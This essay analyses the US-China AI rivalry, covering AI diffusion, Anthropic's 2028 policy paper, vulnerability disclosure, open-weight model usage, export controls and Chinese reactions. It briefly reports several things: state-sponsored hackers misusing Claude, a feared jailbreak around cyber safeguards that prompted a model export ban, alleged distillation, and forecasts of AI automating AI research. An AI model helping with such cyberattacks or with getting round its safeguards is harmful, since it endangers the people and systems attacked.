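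Chinese companies make over 80% of the world's commercial drones, while American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that these rules made drones 100 times more expensive to build in the United States. If small autonomous drones become reliable, China may be able to field them in large numbers sooner than the United States, even with a weaker AI model. That would support Ding's view that inventing a technology is not enough, but it would weaken his relative optimism about America's position.

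### First access to a Chinese Mythos

Slow adoption is least reassuring in the case of finding software flaws. Anthropic fears that if a Mythos-class model had been built in China, the CCP would have been the first to use it. According to Ding's newsletter, this fear has "some validity" because of China's 2021 Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. These require a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, so the government may hear of the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

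It is unclear how the rules would apply to an AI lab. If a Chinese lab's model found a flaw in Firefox, the flaw would be in someone else's product, and a duty to report flaws does not obviously include a duty to hand over the model that finds them. According to a study Ding quotes, the rules also leave unclear who counts as a provider of network products, how close a researcher's ties to a provider can be before the law applies, and how serious a flaw must be. The study also casts doubt on whether the ministry could handle the number of reports the rules seem to require, and a model like Mythos would produce thousands more. Meanwhile, Chinese researchers have continued to help disclose flaws.

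But Beijing would not need these rules to get the model. As Anthropic noted when it barred Chinese-owned customers in 2025, Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and a lab would find it very hard to refuse. Beijing could therefore plausibly get access first, provided that officials recognised what the lab had built before it released the weights to everyone.

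The advantage would be temporary but could still be serious. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reported that Anthropic estimated others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and that developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox project shows how much a well-organised defender can do. But most defenders are less well organised. Slow diffusion makes a short lead more dangerous in this case, because thousands of companies and public bodies have to install each fix, while an attacker needs only a small team and one hole that is still open.

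Some evidence already suggests that attackers are moving quickly. After Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025, Anthropic said it had expected such capabilities to develop but was struck by how fast they did so at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### What a country would lead in

Anthropic's unfavourable scenario assumes that China adopts AI faster than the United States. Ding thinks the evidence suggests the opposite. China has large cloud-computing companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, but the rate of cloud adoption among its businesses is half the American rate. He calls this kind of shortfall a "diffusion deficit". Businesses often use AI models through the cloud, so the gap is relevant, but it is only indirect evidence about AI adoption. Beijing's "AI+" programme is also meant to speed up adoption, so past rates may not predict future ones.

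Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, also compare AI to electricity and expect a country's success to depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through industry. Alvin Graylin is a fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser was formerly the US intelligence community's chief financial officer. They call the idea that one country could keep the gains from very advanced AI to itself a "mirage", because open models and falling prices would pass much of the benefit to users elsewhere.

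They are more worried than Ding about America's position. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, leads in batteries, power generation and robotics, and is on course to account for about 45% of global manufacturing value added by 2030. These figures are compatible with Ding's. American companies could adopt AI faster in offices and software while Chinese companies adopt it faster in factories. Which country was ahead might then depend on whether one cared more about productivity in services or about making drones.

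Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that China is racing to build human-level AI. They point to Beijing's guidance against buying the H200, which was better than any chip Chinese labs could get at home. A country that wanted the best models above all else would have bought the chips, they argue. But Beijing might accept weaker models for a few years to build up its own chip industry for a longer contest.

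The two countries' AI is also harder to separate than Anthropic's scenarios suggest. Before Perplexity offered Moonshot's model, it offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 with further training to remove censorship. Ding cites SGLang, an open-source program for running AI models, as another connection. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The United States also depends on researchers who trained abroad, who make up more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working there.

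On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Developers who shop around for models are probably more sensitive to price than most customers, so the 61% figure overstates China's share of the whole market, but the rise shows how easily some users will switch. A government in Singapore or Abu Dhabi can also combine Chinese weights, American chips and its own training data in one system, and it is not obvious whose norms would govern the result.

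Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks Amodei "Lead in what?" in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply to Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but argues that different countries could lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions. He would ask of any lead whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release. If China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, that would be a serious advantage wherever its models ranked.

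Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead does not meet this test by itself, because it measures the time between models and not what the leader could do with that time. A year's lead could matter a great deal in cyber operations, but it might matter very little for drones if the country with the better model could not build enough of them.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

AI could help with its own adoption, unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor. A system that did an engineer's work could help to plan a factory's new layout, rewrite its old software and train its staff. If so, some of the delay that Ding found with past technologies would shrink as AI improved.

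AI could also change the contest before it spreads far. The first organisations to reorganise around AI are the companies that build it, and each has far fewer people than an army or an industry. If their models speed up research, the leading company can pull further ahead while the rest of the economy works much as before. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. This shows how fast one organisation can change, though it does not mean that research progress also increased eightfold.

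A reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book objected in a comment on the newsletter that Ding had almost ignored this possibility. Ding does address it briefly, citing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work. Ding asks the reader to imagine making such adjustments across a whole economy or army. It is a good question, but the example also supports the other side, since the engineers found a new way of working within a single project.

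Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is critical. All three now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a safe way to shorten them.

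Kapoor and colleagues take AI-driven AI research seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers AI agents wrote based on open-ended research. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers, such as much of programming. The result matters for the 2028 paper because the compounding lead it describes depends on AI doing research, which involves choosing good questions as well as writing code. But the result is about current agents, and it could change quickly.

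Better AI would help most with the technical barriers among Steckler's eight, and perhaps with testing and paperwork. It would help less with factories, Congress or a commander's duty to approve the use of force. Steckler expects a major war to lower most of the barriers, but warns that it might then be too late to redesign training and supply chains or to replace Chinese parts.

### The dispute over 2028

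Ding also mocks the paper's deadline, which is later than Amodei's January 2025 forecasts, and jokes that next year's paper will say 2030. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has always heard that human-level AI was two years away.

Since then, one prominent set of forecasts has moved in the opposite direction. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the group's milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The August forecast was slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,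 2026).

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

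The forecasters' main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level their scenario did not reach until five months later. The estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

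The group's record gives some reason for caution too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. Progress was slower than they had predicted, but still much closer to their scenario than to Ding's joke about a date that never gets nearer.

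The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress but make no such forecast. Anthropic expects transformative AI to be in use in fields such as finance and health care in 2028, and to be shifting the military balance. Ding gives no date for AI of this kind, but his theory implies that in 2028 armies and economies will still work largely as they do today, whichever country has the better model.

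If superhuman AI researchers existed in 2027, Ding would therefore have been wrong to mock that date, but he could still be right about power. It would be stronger evidence against his view if an army or a large industry reorganised itself around a new model within a year. It would count against Anthropic's view if such models existed by 2028 and the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army were still running trials.

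## The charge of commercial interest, and the dispute over open models

Ding thinks Anthropic is mistaken to rank the intelligence of models above their adoption. Other critics think this ranking suits Anthropic's business, because the company makes its money by selling some of the most capable models.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, made this charge in an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. He accuses Anthropic of using real dangers from China to justify rules that would entrench its position. His alternative, which is close to Ding's, is for the United States to concentrate on spreading its AI widely. He argues that most businesses do not need the best model, and that one offering 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost will win far more customers.

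Leamer disagrees with the paper's requests less than his tone suggests. He supports stronger enforcement against chip smuggling and better defences against distillation, and doubts only that they are enough. He also says Anthropic wants strict safety rules at home and broad restrictions on open-source AI, but the paper asks for neither. Anthropic has separately lobbied for safety testing. The paper describes open-weight models as a danger, but Leamer is inferring that Anthropic wants broad restrictions on them.

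Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, calls the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture" in *6 months to live for open models* (2026). The term means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors. He says that Anthropic has published little technical evidence against the Chinese labs and would gain a great deal if Washington banned them. He also argues that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as the company says, it should be able to secure them itself. He accepts that the campaign may have begun with a genuine business concern.

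The technology writer Alberto Romero, in *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, thinks Anthropic's real objection to open models is economic, since subscriptions are hard to sell when a cheaper model is easy to get. He finds its complaints about copying hypocritical. A judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading more than seven million pirated books, but that training on books was fair use.

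Anthropic would clearly gain from the policies it requests. With fewer chips, Chinese labs would find it harder to train and run their models, and without distillation those models would probably be worse. Promoting American AI abroad would bring Anthropic customers. It is harder to show that Anthropic requests these policies for this reason, and even if it does, they could still be good policy. A vaccine maker profits when governments recommend vaccination, but the case for vaccinating people depends on whether the vaccine works.

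Anthropic's record also gives some reason to think it is sincere. It gave up revenue in 2025 by turning away Chinese-owned customers. Amodei and Pottinger had called for tighter chip controls before DeepSeek released R1, when Chinese open models had hardly any of the traffic on OpenRouter and posed little competition. Neither point is conclusive, because refusing Chinese-owned customers also makes Claude harder to distil, and a company can hold a view sincerely for years and push it harder once doing so becomes profitable.

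Anthropic's commercial motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check. Independent analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes, but Anthropic detects the suspicious accounts on its own service and decides how much of the evidence to publish. Lambert's complaint that the evidence is thin is therefore a better reason for doubt than the fact that Anthropic would profit.

### How open models compete with paid access

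A company with a closed model keeps the weights private and charges for each token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Nobody else can sell the same model without the company's permission, so the company can set a price that covers the cost of training and leaves a profit. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Competition among these sellers pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model.

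Developers can still make money from open models. Romero says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu give away their weights and charge for access to models on their own servers, because most customers would rather not run the models themselves. He adds that China can accept lower revenue if open models spread its technical standards and become the default in countries where American AI is expensive or unavailable.

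The price difference can be very large. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek's stronger V4-Pro costs about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 and gets comparable benchmark scores. But some open models are expensive. Froman and McGuire report that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, which is more than some versions of the leading American models cost. K3 is also too large for an ordinary computer and needs specialised chips, almost all of which come from American companies.

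Customers also get more control. They can adapt an open model to their own data, run it on servers they trust, and keep using it whatever the developer does later. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing. An American AI company can therefore lose business to a Chinese model even if the customer pays the model's developer nothing.

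The terms may get worse. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the CCP found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Under such a restriction, customers would keep what they had already downloaded but might not get the next version. The harm would depend on how they use the model. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

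### How widely companies use Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter. In the week ending 22 November 2026, six of its nine most used models were Chinese, and those six processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That share excludes any Chinese models outside the top nine. In July, Chinese models processed about 60% of the tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter, according to a Bloomberg figure in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

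OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through its marketplace. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, people who subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT, and companies like Airbnb that run a downloaded model themselves. They also leave out most AI use in China. When OpenRouter was handling about 3 trillion tokens a day, China's total was 140 trillion, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics.

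Tokens are also a poor measure of how much customers value a model. AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent may re-read its own work dozens or hundreds of times, and developers have good reason to use a cheap model for that. American models do better when measured by spending. Chen (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on software implementation, the task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most, while the leading Chinese model took 10.1%.

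The software company Vercel runs a similar service and publishes shares of both tokens and spending. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending, according to Vercel (2026). In July, Vercel found that open models had risen to 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending. On 22 August they reached 62% of tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). These figures include open models from outside China, but DeepSeek alone accounted for more than three-quarters of the open-model volume in June.

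A broader sample shows a slower change. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that 6.1% of its customers that bought AI in July paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Chinese models do better when measured by downloads. They had overtaken American open models in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand (2026) in *The ATOM Report*.

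The House committees obtained usage records that marketplaces do not have. Airbnb told them that Chinese models helped with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarised roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and this became public only after an independent developer noticed. The committees chose companies already known to use Chinese AI, so the records show how such companies use it but not how common that use is.

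In the summer of 2026, open models had a large share of usage and a small but growing share of spending, so Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason to worry about them than in January 2025, when Amodei first made his case.

### The open letter of July 2026

On 12 July, Lambert wrote that many sources were describing White House talks on an executive order about open models. He expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5, probably within six months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days later, and its performance alarmed people in Silicon Valley and Washington. By 20 July, officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The White House then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's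 Fable model, and Bessent said sanctions were possible.

Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 initial signatories, including Palantir. Meta also signed that day. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

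The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that open weights let customers save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems, avoid dependence on one supplier, and look for flaws themselves. They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted measures against unlawful copying. They never mention China, although a Chinese model set off the dispute.

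The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and DoorDash, which also signed, saves money by using Chinese models. Axios suggested that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. This is less true of OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as siding with Anthropic. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit its signatories to anything, but Anthropic could also have signed and avoided a good deal of criticism.

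Anthropic became the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei explained why in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not address his main fear, a powerful model that China trains in secret for its army and security services, or stop criminals from downloading open models. He said it would protect American AI companies from competition, which had never been his goal.

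Amodei repeated his requests for chip controls and action against distillation, and called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open models widen access and increase competition, but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

His denial fits the 2028 paper, which asks for no ban. But Lambert had complained about the effect of Anthropic's requests. American products built on open models depend on a supply of better versions, so sanctions on the labs that make them could do much of the same damage as a ban. The 2028 paper asks the government to punish labs that distil American models, but doesn't say how. Mandatory testing could also keep some open models off the market, because a developer cannot stop users from removing the safeguards after release. Even without a ban, Anthropic's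 proposals could cut American companies off from the best Chinese open models. Whether that would be justified depends on how dangerous those models are and how much the labs copied from American ones.

McGuire said at the end of July that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. He said the talks were about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open. A ban on those models would still have affected American start-ups that relied on them.

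Washington has since moved towards milder measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over the distillation claims. Listing a lab might not have kept its models out. Zhipu was already on the list, and one of its models was the third most used on OpenRouter in November.

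On 20 November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials had not yet restricted those models or punished their makers, according to AsiaOne's version of the story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In their report that day, the chairmen of the two House committees proposed that federal contractors not use Chinese models on government work, and that operators of critical infrastructure not use them for their riskiest tasks. They also wanted a national effort to build American open models. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI already offered some, but the committees found none that could compete on both price and performance.

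Going into December 2026, American companies could still use Chinese open models. Lambert had predicted a ban within six months, but none had come, and about a month remained.

### Exporting American AI

Anthropic's request that Washington promote American AI abroad is the one most directly tied to its sales. Washington had already adopted this policy in July 2025, when Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. The program supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a package of chips, models and applications.

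In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, describes the drawbacks of both loose and strict controls. Supporters of exports want to "flood the zone" with American technology so that it becomes the world standard, but some of it will then reach China and Russia. Supporters of strict controls want to prevent that, but buyers who cannot get American products turn to other suppliers, as they did with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. Reinsch thinks neither side has the answer and that the United States would do better to innovate faster.

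On 12 June 2026, the government showed how quickly controls could override promotion when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the ban as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. Fable had been on sale for three days. It returned on 30 June, after the government reversed its decision.

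The order was based on nationality, so it also covered foreigners working in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser say such a rule locks most engineers at American labs out of their own labs' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This probably overstates the effect, since some of those people will have become American citizens.

They also think the episode did lasting damage to trust in American suppliers. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open model and advertised access without borders. The Japanese lab Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir advised its customers around the world to use open models to "control their fate". The order gave competitors a very good sales argument, though it can have affected only the timing and advertising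 of Z.ai's release, because nobody can train a frontier model in a day.

The number of customers the order drove away is less clear. By November, Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row, so the run began around the start of May, well before the order. Open models were also becoming more popular on Vercel's service between April and June, and their low price is enough to explain much of that. The loss of trust is plausible, especially among governments, but governments choose suppliers slowly and mostly outside these marketplaces.

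Foreign buyers still had reason to worry after Fable returned. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest American models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration later drew up a framework for such models but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

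American open models would meet this worry better than anything Anthropic sells, because no government can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. They would also give other countries an alternative to Chinese AI, which is the purpose of Anthropic's request. But adversaries could download them too, and the models would compete with Claude. The Commerce Department wanted to encourage American companies to build open models, according to a Wired report that Romero quotes. Anthropic did not propose this in the 2028 paper. Its security concerns and its commercial interest are both possible explanations.

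## Responses in China and the prospects for cooperation

Chinese state media also accuse Anthropic of acting from commercial motives. Science and Technology Daily responded to the 2028 paper on 10 June, calling it closer to lobbying than to independent research. According to the newspaper, Anthropic wants to make its own technology look superior by describing Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and copied models. The newspaper says the company also wants to turn Washington against its competitors and win customers abroad with the government's help. It attributes this to anxiety about price. Generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models reportedly costs two to three times as much as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The newspaper advises Anthropic to charge less and stop hiring "geopolitical analysts", a job the company had advertised at up to $295,000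 a year.

The article expressly sets aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals, and it does not answer the claims about repression or the Chinese military.

In September, the CCP-owned newspaper Global Times responded to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI development while widening America's lead over China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the response as *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain in the short term by making AI sound more dangerous than it is. The industry commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei contradicts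 himself by asking for both China's cooperation and restrictions on China in the same essay. Xiang's objection matters more for the prospects of an agreement because it does not depend on Amodei's motives.

China's Foreign Ministry has been milder. Five days after Anthropic published the paper, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation and rejected political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes's *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI* (2026).

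Chinese AI companies have said less in public about Anthropic, but some of their executives have talked about chips. Anthropic quotes one, from a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese officials and state media are more likely to call the controls futile. Anthropic suspects they do this to influence American policymakers.

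### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, responded in a personal blog post on 13 September that spread widely. Irene Zhang, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated parts of it (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu expects AI to lead either to communism, in which everyone lives much better, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to prevent the second outcome. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

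Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. Apart from the insult, though, Liu's reasoning is much like Anthropic's. Both think AI will be so powerful that it matters enormously who controls it, and both keep building it because they don't trust their rivals. Liu writes code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips, and he expects that within a year AI will do this as well as he does. He keeps working because other companies would end his career even if he stopped. But Liu would give everyone the most capable AI, whereas Anthropic wants democracies to get it first.

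Comments on the post and on the forums Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive, according to Zhang, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Several large outlets covered the post sympathetically, including the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek neither defended Liu nor asked him to take the post down. These reactions are a poor guide to Chinese opinion in general, because most of the commenters work in technology and write under censorship. Liu broke off his description of communism, saying he was worried about the censors.

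Zhang thinks Anthropic became a target because Chinese readers struggle to believe that its leaders mean what they say. At a conference in Seoul, she explained Amodei's argument for a democratic lead to a Chinese attendee who has worked around AI for years, and he asked whether there was really nothing else to it. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing look for the motive in company accounts and opinion polls, and often suspect a coordinated plot against China. Chinese engineers had assumed that their American counterparts shared their ambitions, and they are now furious to discover that some Americans think a new Cold War is under way.

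This explains why Chinese critics so often bring up Anthropic's prices. It also makes any safety negotiation harder, because officials who think warnings about AI are a sales technique have little reason to make concessions in response.

### The Chinese case

The Chinese case starts from the premise that China has as much right as any country to develop AI. Global Times says Amodei portrays China's "legitimate development" as a threat. On this view, chip controls are containment, and an American company that asks for them in the name of safety is using a shared problem to hold back a competitor. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators also argue that containment will fail because each new restriction pushes Chinese firms to become self-sufficient.

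The constructive part of the argument is that open models spread benefits that a few American companies would otherwise keep. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* describes a version of this case from Beijing Cultural Review, a journal influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals. That version presents DeepSeek's rise as a challenge to an American technology monopoly. Ding, who published Lu's analysis in his newsletter, found some of the journal's comparisons too crude. Xi Jinping committed to open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, in what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* described as his most substantive speech on AI so far. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the same conference, most of them in the Global South.

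The wide use of Chinese models abroad supports the claim about shared benefits, and the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models supports the worry about dependence on American firms. But Chinese developers can also stop sharing their models. Anthropic says that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models private, although Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly two months after the paper. ChinaTalk's writers were unsure whether Xi's commitment would last. The Chinese case also largely fails to address Anthropic's main fear, since an open model does nothing to stop the CCP from using AI on people in China.

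### Whether a lead helps in negotiation

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It argues that the prospects for such talks are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It does not explain in any detail how a lead would help, though there is a plausible mechanism.

If the United States were two years ahead, it could keep a promise to test each new model for six months before release without being overtaken. It could also offer things China wanted, such as chips, in exchange for limits on Chinese models. China would have little chance of winning by racing, so it might prefer an agreement that slowed both sides. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry that the other would cheat and pull ahead within months.

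An agreement limiting both countries would keep China two years behind for as long as it lasted, so China might refuse to sign until it had caught up. The United States, with its lead, would also have less need of an agreement. Washington can use chips in a negotiation only if it is willing to sell them, and the 2028 paper does not name any Chinese concession that would justify relaxing the controls. If the controls will stay whatever China does, they give China no reason to agree to a limit.

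McGuire, who wants a larger American lead, avoids part of this problem by identifying something the United States could give up. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, quote his view that talks should aim for some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI. He would keep export controls out of the talks, and he doesn't think tightening them would rule out cooperation on safety.

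Xiang's charge of contradiction is too strong, since rivals can compete in one area and negotiate in another. But Amodei is asking China to help with a plan that would also widen America's lead over it for the next three to five years, and China could reasonably want something in return.

Hostile language may make cooperation harder. In a letter to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, 2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. He cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats, though he notes that the study did not cover political leaders. Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but he would put less emphasis on the contest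 between democracy and autocracy and more on what both countries stand to lose.

Falcucci takes as a model the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Amodei also mentioned. Those talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so they fit the objection better than Anthropic's claim. The comparison is limited, because each side could already destroy the other and could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and neither condition clearly holds for AI.

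### The talks from 2024 to 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Chhabra, now Anthropic's head of national security, was then at the White House and helped lead the American delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to SecurityWeek, the Americans raised the misuse of AI and the Chinese protested American restrictions. Later that year, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

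MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 the turning point that brought the two governments back to discussing AI. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. At the May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep the models away from "nonstate actors". Scholars at Tsinghua University consider preventing misuse by such groups the most promising area for early cooperation.

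In July the two governments were still arranging a date for AI talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that they planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that former American officials favoured talks because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese state media said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing.

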